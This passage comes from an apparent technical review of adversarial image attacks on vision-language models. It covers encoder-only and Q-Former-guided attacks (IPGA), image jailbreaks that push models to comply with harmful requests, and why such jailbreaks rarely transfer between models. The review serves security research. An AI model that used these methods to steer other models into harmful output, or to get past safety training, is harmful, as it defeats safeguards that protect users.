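The first three models have Q-Formers, and the other two have projections. For captions, picture targets did better on all five, by 5.5 to 12.7 points. For questions, text targets did slightly better on all five, but only BLIP-2's difference is clearly larger than sampling error. LLaVA's difference is ten questions out of 1,065. Picture targets may have lost their lead on questions because a short answer, such as a colour, gives an image generator little to draw. The question test is also easier to pass, because if the right answer is "yes", the only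 plausible false answer is "no", and an image that merely confuses the model could produce it.

In more than a third of cases in the caption test, an image altered by at most 8/255 made LLaVA give a caption that the attacker had specified as text. Neither the modality gap nor the connector prevented this.

### What could explain the conflict

Attacks with the same kind of target thus succeeded in 0.7 per cent of cases in one study and 37.6 per cent in another. The model is unlikely to explain the difference, since both studies used LLaVA with CLIP and Vicuna-13B. Neither study isolated the cause, so the explanations below are interpretation.

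The most obvious difference between the tests is their success criteria. LLaVA only has to name the right content in the caption test, but in the jailbreak test it has to recognise the subject, connect it with a vague question and then comply. An image that conveys the subject weakly might pass the caption test fairly often but the jailbreak test hardly ever.

Refusals could also contribute. The published rates don't distinguish between LLaVA missing the subject and LLaVA recognising it but declining to answer. If a text target brings the image's representation closer to that of text, it might trigger the model's safety training, which was done mostly on text. Balakrishnan and Mendapara later observed something similar in GPT-4o, where making degraded writing easier to read turned many reading failures into refusals. For LLaVA this is speculation, but asking the model what each altered image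 shows could test it.

The losses also differed. Zhao and colleagues maximised a similarity, while Shayegani and colleagues minimised a Euclidean distance, and their algorithm has no step that scales the vectors to equal length. If the vectors were not scaled, the image's vector had to match the text's vector in length as well as direction. The choice of loss can make a large difference. When Mei and colleagues replaced cosine similarity with Euclidean distance in their attack, the caption score fell to only 39.6, compared with 7.1 before. However, their attack pushes vectors apart, and a loss that works poorly for that may still work well for bringing them together.

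Shayegani and colleagues point to the modality gap. They speculate that optimising an image to match a text moves it far from the region where real images lie, giving the model an input unlike any it was trained on. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) compares the distances from captions and from images to their tenth-nearest neighbours among CLIP's image embeddings, treating the captions as the foreign group. The same measure could be applied to altered images to test whether text targets move them out of the usual region. The lack of a budget for pixel changes also fits the speculation. Changes of at most 8/255 keep an image near an ordinary photograph, whereas an optimiser without such a limit can move it much further towards a text target. A tight budget may therefore have helped the text targets in the caption test.

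*Continual Learning with Vision-Language Models via Semantic-Geometry Preservation* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with images altered for a different purpose. Its training method perturbs new images towards old categories so that a model does not forget those categories. According to the paper, a text target alone can be unreliable because the image may match the direction of the text embedding without acquiring the visual patterns of the category. The method therefore adds a second loss term that pulls the image towards the category's average image vector.

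Recent theory suggests why matching a text's direction may achieve so little. Chowers, Barzelay and Naparstek (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, show that under certain conditions contrastive training separates images and texts by one constant vector g, at right angles to the embeddings. Write a text's vector as u + g, and suppose the attacker moves an image's vector v by some multiple of g. Then

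(v + αg)·(u + g) = v·u + α‖g‖²

The second term is the same for every text. The move brings the image equally closer to "a tractor" and "a bowl of soup", so it improves the score without making the image any more like a tractor. A picture target offers no such gain because it is already on the image side of the gap. This would fit the scores of Zhao and colleagues, in which text-target images had almost twice the similarity of a fitting picture (0.570 against 0.313) but influenced other models less. It can't be the whole explanation, because in Zhang and colleagues' tests on ImageBind, altered images also came closer to the chosen label than to all the competing labels, which movement along g could not achieve.

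A picture target may have one more advantage. Its whole-image vector was computed from a real set of patch vectors, so optimising an image to match the whole-image vector may also pull the image's patch vectors towards that set. A text target has no corresponding patch vectors, so an image could match the text's vector while its patch vectors carry no recognisable content for the connector to pass on.

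### Steering a description and spoiling one

Picture targets don't always work either. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, tested them on four small open models released in 2024 and 2025. The "weakest link" is the vision encoder, not the connector. They drew 1,000 random pairs of ImageNet photographs and altered the first in each pair over 50 steps to minimise the mean squared difference between its encoder output and the second's. In their example, the model mistakes a picture of a tank for an ambulance. They also ran an untargeted version that maximises the distance from the image's own original encoding. A small language model judged the results by comparing one-sentence descriptions. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the budget as a fraction of the full pixel range.

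| Model | Targeted: 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | Untargeted: 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 41.2 | 47.1 | 45.9 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| FastVLM-7B | 26.4 | 27.7 | 29.5 | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9.2 | 20.9 | 25.0 | 93.7 | 97.7 | 97.5 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 93.0 | 95.7 | 97.1 |

These budgets are large. Even the smallest is more than one and a half times the usual 8/255 (about 0.03), and 0.20 equals 51/255. Shifting pixels by up to a fifth of the full range would normally be visible, although Zini and colleagues describe the changes as imperceptible.

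The figures don't establish Zini and colleagues' claim that Phi-3.5-Vision is highly robust against targeted attacks. Every image permitted with a budget of 0.05 is also permitted with 0.20, so a good optimiser should do at least as well with the larger budget, and usually better. But the success rate fell slightly on Phi and hardly rose on FastVLM, which suggests that something other than the budget limited the attack, such as the number or size of the steps. The paper's text names a method that uses only the gradient's sign, while the pseudocode uses the gradient itself, so it isn't clear how far each step moved the image. Zini and colleagues also had to adapt the attack to each model, because some give access to intermediate features and others only to embeddings from a later module. This may explain part of the difference between models. VMA, which optimises for the answer rather than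 an embedding, nearly always succeeded on the related model Phi3 with budgets of 16/255 or less.

Phi's 2 per cent may not include any real successes. About 12 per cent of ImageNet's 1,000 standard categories are breeds of dog, so both photographs show a dog in about 1.4 per cent of random pairs. The judge only checked whether two sentences shared the same main idea, object or action, so an attack that did nothing could pass on those pairs.

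The untargeted rates of 93 per cent and more are easier to believe, because nearly any change in the description counts as success. But the published tables do not include a comparison with random noise of the same size, which could alter some descriptions at a budget of 0.20. *Chain of Attack* also reports that large models are much easier to mislead into giving an unrelated answer than a chosen one.

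A counterpart to the earlier inequality helps explain why spoiling an answer works so well. For a matrix such as LLaVA's, which maps a smaller space into a larger one without collapsing any direction,

‖W·a − W·b‖ ≥ σ_min(W)·‖a − b‖

where σ_min(W) is the smallest singular value. With a and b now the vectors of the altered and the original image, a large change in the encoder's output cannot vanish in the connector. Mei and colleagues use this as their justification for attacking the encoder alone, and report a smallest singular value of about 0.597 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. But that model's connector has two layers, and differences can disappear in the GELU between them, so the singular value of one matrix doesn't give a lower limit for the whole connector. The guarantee holds for the original LLaVA only.

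In practice the disturbance also gets through in LLaVA-1.5. Changes of at most 4/255, far below the budgets of Zini and colleagues, cut the average caption score on COCO from 104.8 to 5.8 across three models. Two were LLaVA-1.5 in different sizes, and the third was OpenFlamingo, an open version of Flamingo with cross-attention, whose score fell from 79.7 to 3.7. Question-answering accuracy fell proportionally more on TextVQA, where the model has to read writing in the picture, than on VQAv2, a collection of general questions. It fell from 33.3 to 8.1 per cent on TextVQA and from 66.2 to 36.3 per cent on VQAv2.

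Access to the full model, rather than only the encoder, would have gained the attacker little on captions. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the encoder-only attack lowered the COCO score to 5.5 on the full test set. One standard attack through the full model lowered it to 13.1, and a stronger combination of attacks lowered it to 3.1. Mei and colleagues estimate that the stronger combination would have taken 41.9 hours, while their encoder-only attack took 5.3.

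## Attacks guided by a Q-Former, and the evidence on cross-attention

Encoder-only attacks don't use the connector. Cao and colleagues' Intermediate Projector Guided Attack (IPGA) does, altering an image until the outputs of a Q-Former match a caption the attacker chose. In their captioning tests, it beat every encoder-only method on all five models. The Q-Former seems to help the attacker find good changes to the encoder's output, even when the attacked model has no Q-Former. The results fit this explanation better than the paper's stronger claim that the connector is a new attack surface.

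"Intermediate" refers to training, because the attack uses the Q-Former from the end of BLIP-2's first training stage, before it is connected to a large language model. The text transformer trained alongside the queries is still in place then, so the attacker can compare the Q-Former's 32 outputs directly with a text.

### Three training objectives as attack losses

The first training stage had three objectives, and IPGA turns each of them into a loss. The contrastive loss compares the outputs for the altered image, q₁ to q₃₂, with two text vectors: e_tar for the target caption and e_orig for a description of the original image. With

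t = maxᵢ cos(qᵢ, e_tar) and c = maxᵢ cos(qᵢ, e_orig)

the loss is

L_ITC = γ · max(c − t, 0) − t

and Cao and colleagues set γ to 1. Suppose the bicycle photograph starts with c = 0.5, while its best match with "a tractor in a field" is t = 0.2. The loss is then 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, and the optimiser can lower it by raising t or reducing c. Once t overtakes c, the first term is zero and only t counts. Because of the maximum, only the best-matching output for each caption affects the gradient at any step.

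The generation loss falls as the Q-Former's text transformer assigns more probability to the target caption. It again pushes the image away from the original description, but with the opposite timing. As published, the formula leaves out the original description until the target caption is more probable, and from then on the loss keeps falling as the original description becomes less probable. With the matching loss, the attack aims to make the classifier from the first training stage accept the altered image with the target caption and reject it with the original description.

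Of the three losses, only the contrastive loss is used to match a chosen embedding, that of a target text in the Q-Former's own space. The generation loss resembles the attacks that optimise for the answer, but uses a small text model in place of the victim's language model. In an ablation on four models, the generation loss had the greatest influence.

When the aim is to replace the whole caption, IPGA adds an encoder term, L_enc, which pulls the encoder's whole-image vector towards the target text and away from the original one:

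L = α · (L_ITC + L_ITG + L_ITM) + (1 − α) · L_enc

Cao and colleagues use α = 0.25, which gives the encoder loss three quarters of the weight. Its actual influence may be smaller, because it is a cosine and stays between −1 and 1, while the generation loss can be several times larger. Of the five values they tried between 0 and 1, 0.25 brought the models' captions closest to the target, so the attack works best when it combines an ordinary encoder loss with the Q-Former's.

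### Replacing the whole caption

Cao and colleagues ran IPGA in the same caption test as AttackVLM with text targets and with picture targets, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs and a perturbation budget of 8/255. Each photograph's target was a random COCO caption. The strongest baseline was usually Chain of Attack, which captions the altered image at every step and uses the result to guide the next step. On LLaVA-NeXT, AttackVLM with picture targets did better than Chain of Attack.

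| Model | Connector | Strongest baseline | IPGA | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | Q-Former | 74.5% | 87.4% | 12.9 |
| InstructBLIP | Q-Former | 68.7% | 75.1% | 6.4 |
| MiniGPT-4 | Q-Former | 74.8% | 87.2% | 12.4 |
| LLaVA | projection | 49.5% | 51.9% | 2.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | projection | 34.2% | 40.4% | 6.2 |

The average gain is 10.6 points for models with a Q-Former and 4.3 for those without. But InstructBLIP, which has a Q-Former, gained barely more than LLaVA-NeXT, which doesn't. LLaVA's gain is 24 images out of 1,000, about the size of the sampling error.

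### Changing one answer

A fake caption replaces everything in the picture at once. An attacker might prefer to change the colour of one coat and leave the rest of the street alone, so that nothing else in the model's answers looks wrong. For the 1,065 GQA questions with invented false answers, Cao and colleagues drop the encoder term and use only the Q-Former's three losses. (Their list of settings gives α = 0, which would drop the Q-Former instead. The description of the method has α = 1, so this is presumably a slip.)

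On LLaVA, IPGA produced the false answer in 66.3 per cent of cases, compared with 61.2 for Chain of Attack and 46.1 for AttackVLM with image targets. Each image also had a second question, about a different part of the picture, that all the models had answered correctly before the attack. BLIP-2 still answered 60.9 per cent of these questions correctly after Chain of Attack and 80.6 per cent after IPGA.

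The extension, IPGA-R, protects the rest of the picture explicitly. At each step it ranks the 32 outputs by their similarity to the target text and leaves the top three free to change. It holds the other 29 near their original values with a penalty:

L_res = Σ ‖qᵢ(altered) − qᵢ(original)‖²

where the sum runs over those 29 outputs. In one example, the attacker wants a brown house to pass for red while a boy's snowsuit stays as it is. The best match with "red" rises from 0.18 to 0.36, and the best match with "snowsuit" hardly moves.

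With IPGA-R, BLIP-2's accuracy on the unrelated questions rose to 85.2 per cent, though some of the questions needed only a yes or no, so a model could get them right without reading the picture properly. IPGA-R also slightly raised the attack's success rate on the three models with Q-Formers, but slightly lowered it on LLaVA, to 65.5 per cent. Leaving more than three outputs free, up to nine, protected unrelated content less well and did not raise the success rate further.

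Accuracy on unrelated questions also improved on LLaVA and LLaVA-NeXT, which have no Q-Former. The penalty must therefore have limited changes in the encoder's patch vectors, because the image reaches those models only through these vectors.

On 500 GQA images, the better of the two versions succeeded in 16.6 per cent of cases on GPT-4 and 10.6 per cent on Gemini 2.5. The best baseline succeeded in 10.4 per cent on GPT-4 and 6.2 per cent on Gemini 2.5.

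### After compression and purification

Cao and colleagues also cleaned the altered images before the models received them. Their methods included reducing the number of colour levels, JPEG compression, NRP (a network trained to remove perturbations) and DiffPure (which adds noise to the image and reconstructs it with a diffusion model). The table gives IPGA-R's success rates on the GQA questions, in per cent.

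| Model | Fewer colour levels | JPEG | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 81.9 | 22.2 | 15.8 | 6.9 |
| InstructBLIP | 84.0 | 21.0 | 16.5 | 6.1 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 64.4 | 17.9 | 14.9 | 10.4 |
| LLaVA | 54.2 | 13.7 | 10.0 | 5.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 40.4 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 6.6 |

IPGA-R outperformed Chain of Attack and AttackVLM with image targets in every comparison, but after DiffPure its lead was never more than 2.4 points. The attack may not have caused all of the remaining successes, because DiffPure's reconstruction of an image can itself lead a model to a wrong answer, and on a yes-or-no question the wrong answer is the one the attacker wants. Running unaltered images through DiffPure would show how often this happens.

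JPEG compression also reduced BLIP-2's accuracy on the unrelated questions to about 64 to 65 per cent, whichever attack preceded the compression. InstructBLIP's accuracy was 93 per cent.

The table probably overstates how well the defences work. Cao and colleagues describe no change to the attack to account for the cleaning, although they call the test "defense-aware". In the earlier attacks on ImageBind, such a change restored most of the success rate lost to JPEG compression.

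### Where the advantage comes from

IPGA's surrogate, the model on which the attacker computes the image, contains the victim's own vision encoder. For three of the five victims, the surrogate's connector is also closely related to the victim's. BLIP-2's connector is the same Q-Former after its second training stage, and MiniGPT-4 reuses BLIP-2's encoder and Q-Former unchanged, according to *InstructTA* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2023).

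The results on LLaVA and LLaVA-NeXT are the hardest to explain by a weakness in the connector. Neither model has a Q-Former, so an image optimised against one can't be exploiting a Q-Former flaw in these models. A simpler explanation is that the Q-Former guides the optimisation better than the methods used in the baselines. It was trained on 129 million captioned images, and attackers can use it to test whether the encoder's output would lead a text model to write the target caption.

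IPGA's Q-Former also reads all the patch vectors, whereas Cao and colleagues' baselines match a single vector for the whole image. Mei and colleagues found that disturbing the patch vectors in LLaVA-1.5 did far more damage than disturbing the class token. Part of IPGA's advantage may therefore come from working on patches, and an encoder-only attack that matched a target picture's patch vectors would be a fairer baseline. Cao and colleagues also attribute the attack's ability to transfer to the Q-Former's first training stage, but they did not test a Q-Former from after the second stage.

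*InstructTA* comes closer to separating encoder from connector. It uses InstructBLIP's Q-Former, which takes the user's question as a second input, so the 32 outputs depend on the question as well as the image. The attacker doesn't know what the user will ask. GPT-4 therefore guesses a question that would fit the target caption and rephrases it nine times, while an image generator draws the caption. The attacker then minimises

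‖Q(x′, pᵢ) − Q(x_tar, pⱼ)‖²

where Q gives the Q-Former's outputs, x_tar is the drawn picture, and pᵢ and pⱼ are random picks from the ten versions of the question. This is a picture target at the connector's output. The full method adds AttackVLM's text target at the encoder.

On BLIP-2, Wang and colleagues counted these successes per 1,000 images:

| Attack | Successes |
|---|---|
| Full method | 519 |
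| Without the text target at the encoder | 472 |
| Without the text target or the rephrased questions | 324 |
| AttackVLM, same kind of picture target at the encoder | 414 |

The last two rows differ mainly in where the attacker matches the drawn picture, and matching at the encoder worked better. One would expect the reverse if the connector were the weak part. The comparison is imperfect because InstructBLIP's Q-Former differs from BLIP-2's and the two attacks measure closeness differently. Rephrasing also had an oddly variable effect, adding 148 successes without the text target but only 15 with it.

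On LLaVA-1.5, the full method succeeded 41 times in 1,000, compared with 18 for the best baseline. The Q-Former came with its own encoder, and only the text target used LLaVA's, so the attacker was optimising over two different encoders at once. That could explain the gain without any contribution from the Q-Former. Success rates are also hard to compare across studies. AttackVLM's text targets succeeded in 37.6 per cent of Cao and colleagues' caption tests on LLaVA and in 1.8 per cent of Wang and colleagues' tests on LLaVA-1.5, but the two studies used different target texts, judging prompts and model versions.

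The most direct claim that the connector is the vulnerable component comes from Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *QAVA*. Their attack has no target. It pushes the Q-Former's outputs away from their original values, using random questions that have nothing to do with the image, in order to spoil the answers to whatever the user asks later. They compared it with an attack that optimises through the whole model, on InstructBLIP with Vicuna-7B and a budget of 8/255:

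| Loss | Questions used in the attack | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | none | 78.0% |
| Whole model | 25 random ones | 54.5% |
| Whole model | the 50 test questions | 42.4% |
| Q-Former outputs | 10 random ones | 44.9% |

An attacker who uses the Q-Former's outputs thus does nearly as much damage as one who knows the questions in advance, in about a twentieth of the time. But Zhang and colleagues compare the Q-Former loss only with a whole-model loss, computed on the model's final output, and don't test a loss on the encoder's output. On two of their four BLIP-2 models, the whole-model loss lowered accuracy more than the Q-Former loss did.

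They suggest that the attack disrupts the interaction between image and text, but in their ablation a single random question worked almost as well as ten (45.7 against 44.9 per cent), so the attack probably damages image information that every question relies on. Disturbing the encoder alone might do the same damage. LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has a different encoder and connector, was much less affected by the same kind of images, falling from 78.3 per cent to between 63.9 and 68.8.

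An experiment on the Q-Former itself would have to compare two altered images that move the encoder's patch vectors equally far, one optimised on the encoder's output and the other on the Q-Former's. If the second image moves the Q-Former's outputs much further and changes far more answers, the Q-Former is amplifying certain small changes. Showing the same two images to LLaVA would then test whether the effect comes from the Q-Former or from the chosen direction in the encoder's output.

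### OpenFlamingo

In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, Schlarmann and Hein (2023) attacked a nine-billion-parameter version of OpenFlamingo that connects CLIP to the language model MPT-7B through cross-attention. They had access to all the model's weights and optimised the images for the answer the model gave. They counted an attack as successful only if the caption contained the target sentence word for word.

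OpenFlamingo can caption an image directly or after four example images with captions. The attacker may control only the image in question or the examples as well. After 500 steps, the success rates were:

| Target and budget | No example images | Four examples, only the query image altered | Four examples, all images altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Please reset your password", 1/255 | 51.7% | 53.2% | 86.0% |
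| "Please reset your password", 4/255 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A longer false health claim, 1/255 | 4.0% | 4.3% | 23.2% |
| A longer false health claim, 4/255 | 83.8% | 89.3% | 100% |

A change of 1/255 per colour value is invisible, but it made the model produce the password sentence about half the time. In a separate run on 100 images with the same size of change, the success rate rose with more computation, from 12 per cent after 100 steps to 56 per cent after 500 and 83 per cent after 5,000.

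Altering the example images raises the success rate considerably. If OpenFlamingo keeps Flamingo's mask, these images can affect the caption only through the language model's self-attention. The attacker also has five images to alter instead of one.

None of this isolates the cross-attention layers, because the gradient runs through the encoder, the resampler, the cross-attention layers and the language model, and the attack can exploit any of them. The untargeted results are more informative because they can be compared with an encoder-only attack. Schlarmann and Hein lowered OpenFlamingo's caption score on COCO from 84.0 to 9.6 with a budget of 1/255, and to 1.7 with 4/255. Captions shuffled at random between images score about 3.0. Mei and colleagues, who used only the encoder's gradients, lowered the score from 79.7 to 3.7 at 4/255. Access to the cross-attention layers could hardly have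 added much, since the encoder-only attack already left captions about as useless as random ones.

Mei and colleagues' averages also allow a rough comparison between connectors. Under the same attack, OpenFlamingo, which uses cross-attention, kept about 5 per cent of its caption score and the two LLaVA-1.5 models together kept about 6 per cent, so cross-attention gave no visible protection against a disturbed encoder.

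### Llama 3.2 Vision

In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) compared LLaVA-1.5-13B with Llama 3.2 Vision, whose cross-attention layers resemble Flamingo's. They attacked both models with untargeted projected gradient descent and measured accuracy on a subset of VQAv2. Llama's accuracy was lower before the attack but fell less, particularly with larger perturbations.

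The smaller loss could have several causes besides cross-attention. A model that answers fewer questions correctly before an attack has fewer correct answers to lose. Meta trained the image encoder of its Llama 3 vision model, while LLaVA's CLIP encoder stayed frozen, and the two systems use different language models. Fox and colleagues mention both architecture and training as possible influences on robustness.

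No published study appears to isolate the effect of the cross-attention layers. Such a study would need two models with the same encoder, language model and training data, one with a projection and the other with cross-attention. Fang and colleagues trained MLPs and resamplers under similarly matched conditions, but they compared accuracy on ordinary images, and both connectors feed the language model's input sequence.

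## Why an image optimised on one model often fails on another

Encoder-only attacks and IPGA work best when the attacker has the victim's own vision encoder. Without it, the attacker has to optimise the image on another model and rely on the attack transferring to the victim. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on more than 40 open models and found almost no transfer, even between models with the same encoder or the same language model. A later paper with some of the same authors attributes these failures to the connector. If that is right, connectors give models some accidental protection, but the evidence for this explanation is incomplete.

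### More than forty models

Most of the models came from Prismatic, a collection whose models differ in encoder, language model and training data but always connect the two networks with a projection. Schaeffer and colleagues added 18 models of their own, pairing six language models with three choices of encoder: CLIP, SigLIP, and SigLIP combined with DINOv2, which was trained on images without captions.

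Schaeffer and colleagues optimised the image for the model's answer, summing the loss over many prompts and, in some experiments, over several models. A single image therefore had to work for every prompt, which they call a universal attack. The prompts were harmful requests, and Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful and useful the answers were. Each pixel could take any value, so the image didn't have to resemble a photograph.

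Schaeffer and colleagues optimised images to attack 30 models, one model at a time. Each image worked on the model it was optimised against, typically within 500 gradient steps, but had little or no effect on any other model. They then optimised a single image against eight models at once, and repeated this for three different groups of eight. Each image worked on all eight models in its group, after about as many steps as a single model needs, but failed on every model outside the group.

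Failures between models with the same encoder are the most relevant to connectors. Prismatic training adjusts the connector and the language model but not the encoder, so two such models compute identical patch vectors from the altered image. The attack must therefore fail because of differences in the connector or the language model.

### Transfer between close relatives

Schaeffer and colleagues next tested four models similar enough that transferring an image between them should have been easy. All four had the same CLIP encoder, the same Vicuna-7B and connectors with the same random initial weights, but three received additional training data. An image optimised on the model without the additional data raised that model's score to 87.5 per cent, and raised the scores of the other three from about 15 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent.

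Further training on the same data also weakened the attack. An image was optimised on a model after one pass through the data, then tested on the same model after three passes. The model scored about 40 per cent, compared with roughly 30 per cent without an attack. Optimising an image on eight close relatives of a target at once usually brought the target's score near the maximum, but an attacker rarely has that many near-copies of the target.

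Even the attack optimised on eight models failed on one closely related model. Its developers had trained it in two stages, as LLaVA's did, while the attacked models had skipped the first stage, which trains only the connector. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that the extra stage gives the connector a different starting point, and conclude that how image features enter the language model plays a critical role in transfer.

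The conclusion is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the connector. A different connector sends different visual tokens to the language model during joint training, so the language model's weights also differ. Swapping the connectors of the two finished models would be a better test. If the image then started working on the two-stage language model, the original connector would have been the obstacle.

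Schaeffer and colleagues also suggest that images give the optimiser too much freedom. A text attack with 20 tokens has about 10¹⁰⁰ possible versions, while an image of 512 by 512 pixels has about 10²'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. There may be a huge number of images that work on eight models, and nothing in the optimisation favours those that also work on a ninth. This would explain why attacking eight models takes no longer than attacking one. It can't be the whole explanation, because image classifiers also take images with thousands of pixels, and attacks on one classifier often work on others.

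Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that transferable attacks are impossible, and they lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated ones. But they dispute a success that Niu and colleagues reported in 2024. Niu and colleagues counted any answer that didn't begin with a stock refusal as a success, and gave no success rates without the attack. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave LLaVA one of the published prompts without any image, the answer was almost the same.

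### One function, two representations

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, propose a general explanation. Attacks on a network's input can transfer, they argue, while attacks on its internal representation do not, unless the two networks' representations line up. They begin with a network A that computes one number from an input x:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

φ(x) is the representation, a vector of H numbers, and w is a fixed vector that reads the output from it. Network B uses the same representation transformed by an invertible matrix Q, and adjusts its reading vector to compensate:

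φ_B(x) = Q⁻¹ φ(x) and w_B = Qᵀ w

The two changes cancel, since (Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x). A and B therefore give the same output for every input, so any change to x harms both equally.

Now suppose the attacker adds a vector δ to the representation instead. A's output changes by w · δ, but B's changes by

(Qᵀw) · δ = w · (Qδ)

In two dimensions, let φ(x) = (1, 2) and w = (3, 0), so model A's output is w·φ(x) = 3. Let Q be a rotation by 90 degrees, [[0, −1], [1, 0]]. Model B then has φ_B(x) = Qᵀφ(x) = (2, −1) and w_B = Qᵀw = (0, −3), and its output is also 3. Adding δ = (0.5, 0) to both representations raises A's output to 4.5 but leaves B's at 3.

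For a rotation chosen at random in H dimensions, Gupta and colleagues work out how much of the effect survives. The most damaging δ of a given length points along w. The ratio of its effect on B to its effect on A is

R = w · (Qw) / ‖w‖²

which is the cosine of the angle between w and a random direction. Its average is zero, so in half of all cases the attack pushes B's output the wrong way. The average size of R, ignoring its sign, is about √(2/(πH)). For H = 4096, the width of Vicuna-7B,

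√(2/(π · 4096)) ≈ 0.0125

so about 1.2 per cent of the effect carries over. Larger effects are extremely rare. By the paper's bound, 2·exp(−½(H − 1)t²), the chance that a tenth or more survives is below three in a billion.

The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't describe an altered image. Pixels are the input x, and in the derivation a change to x harms A and B equally, whatever Q is. Gupta and colleagues get around this by treating text as the vision-language model's data and the image as a disturbance of its activations. That is reasonable from the language model's side, but in a transfer attack the second model uses its own connector to compute new visual tokens from the pixels. The derivation would apply if the attacker could copy visual tokens from one model into another. An altered image can fail on the second model only if the two models respond differently to the same pixels, and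 the derivation assumes that they never do.

Two connectors trained for the same language model are also unlikely to differ by a random rotation, because both have to produce vectors the model can use. Krojer and colleagues trained a connector twice for the same frozen language model, using different random seeds, and half of each visual token's nearest words stayed the same, whereas a random rotation would have changed almost all of them. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may differ in more complicated ways than their model allows.

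### Classifiers and language models

Their experiments on simpler networks fit the theory better. They trained ten copies of a small image classifier that differed only in the random seed, and optimised changes that made it mistake one class for another. Changes to the pixels worked almost as well on the other copies, but changes to the vectors inside the network mostly failed to transfer, although those at the first layer occasionally worked.

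In tests on language models, researchers optimised a soft prompt, a set of 80 vectors placed before the token embeddings of a request. These vectors don't have to match any vocabulary entry. The eight independently trained models fell into three groups, each with a shared embedding width, so a soft prompt optimised on one model could be used as input to the others in its group. The prompts almost never worked on a model other than the one they were optimised on.

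Representation attacks did transfer among a Llama 3 model and 12 fine-tuned versions of it. The average cosine similarity between these models' internal vectors was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for the independent models. These results support the claim that similar geometry lets representation attacks transfer, at least when the models have a common ancestor.

Gupta and colleagues also optimised a piece of text against two Prismatic models at a time and tested it on 14 others. Success rates on the other models ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, and the text seemed to work better on those with the same language model as the pair. The models received no image in this test, so the results are not evidence about their connectors.

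### Similarity before and after the connector

Gupta and colleagues ran 100 images through Prismatic models of equal width to find out where image representations diverge. They extracted vectors from the encoder's patches, the connector's output and the language model's last layer. They found that no two models had similar representations after the connector, but that models built on the same language model had highly similar representations again at the last layer.

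The paper gives no similarity results for the patch vectors, so it is hard to attribute the differences between models to the connector. Models with different encoders presumably produce different patch vectors, and the connector may only pass that difference on. Models with the same frozen encoder produce identical patch vectors from the same image, so any difference in the connector's output must come from the connector. Separate results for pairs of models that share an encoder would have been much more informative.

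The paper also describes the connector's output inconsistently. The abstract mentions attacks that transfer when models are sufficiently aligned after the connector, the main text says that no pair is similar there, and an appendix reports high similarity for some groups of models. The last two statements can both be true because they rely on different measures. The average cosine similarity compares two models' vectors for the same image coordinate by coordinate. The other measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares how each model arranges the images relative to one another:

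CKA = Tr(KL) / √(Tr(KK) · Tr(LL)), with K = AAᵀ and L = BBᵀ

Row i of A is one model's vector for image i, and row i of B is the other model's. If B is a rotated copy of A, so B = AQ for a rotation matrix Q, then BBᵀ = AQQᵀAᵀ = AAᵀ and the CKA is exactly 1, however low the cosine similarity is. Models with high CKA and low cosine similarity might therefore resemble the rotated networks in the derivation.

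The published formula for centred kernel alignment (CKA) omits the centring step. If the 100 vectors share a large common component, the entries are nearly equal within each of K and L, and the result is close to 1 regardless of how the images are arranged. This could inflate the values after the connector and at the last layer, where the appendix reports perfect similarity for all models.

High similarity at the last layer would also be unsurprising because the vector there determines the next token. Two models descended from the same language model should have similar vectors at that layer when they are about to begin their answers with the same word, even if they received quite different visual tokens.

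The sample is also narrow. The images came from CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten categories. At only 32 by 32 pixels, they are unusual inputs for these models, and none was adversarial. Two connectors could produce similar visual tokens for ordinary photographs of horses and lorries but different ones for an image optimised to be far outside their training data.

### Starting the optimisation after the connector

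Gupta and colleagues then took the visual tokens that the connector produced for an image and optimised a change to these vectors, using only the language model. The resulting attacks transferred to other models. They concluded from this and the similarity measurements that the connector prevents image attacks from transferring, while the language models are similar enough to allow transfer.

The optimised visual tokens may not correspond to any image, though, because a projection can reach only a limited part of the language model's input space. The experiment bypasses both the encoder and the connector, so it can't show which would have stopped the attack. It also gives the attacker direct control of the language model's input, which someone who can only upload pictures does not have.

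Its result also seems to contradict the soft-prompt experiment, in which vectors optimised at the language model's input failed on other models. Both results could hold if the visual-token attacks transferred mainly between models built on the same language model. Such models use fine-tuned versions of one network, like the Llama 3 checkpoints, and soft prompts transferred between those checkpoints too. The shared language model would then explain why the attacks transferred, but it would still be unclear what part the connector plays in the failures.

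Encoder-only attacks often succeed, with both projections and Q-Formers, so connectors do not generally block transfer. A trained connector turns the patch vectors of a tractor into visual tokens that its own language model interprets as a tractor, even if another model's connector would represent the tractor differently. But training does not ensure that two connectors' outputs will have the same meaning to their language models when the patch vectors resemble no ordinary picture and were optimised only to produce a certain answer. The connector may therefore limit the transfer of some images and not others.

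### Chameleon, a model without a connector

Chameleon, an open model from Meta, is a useful comparison because it has no separate connector. It converts each image into entries from a fixed vocabulary and processes them in one sequence with the text. Gradients can't pass through the step that picks the nearest vocabulary entry, so Rando and colleagues (2024) replaced it with a smooth approximation during optimisation. Their images got the attacked models to comply with 72.5 per cent of the harmful requests, more than text attacks with the same objective did.

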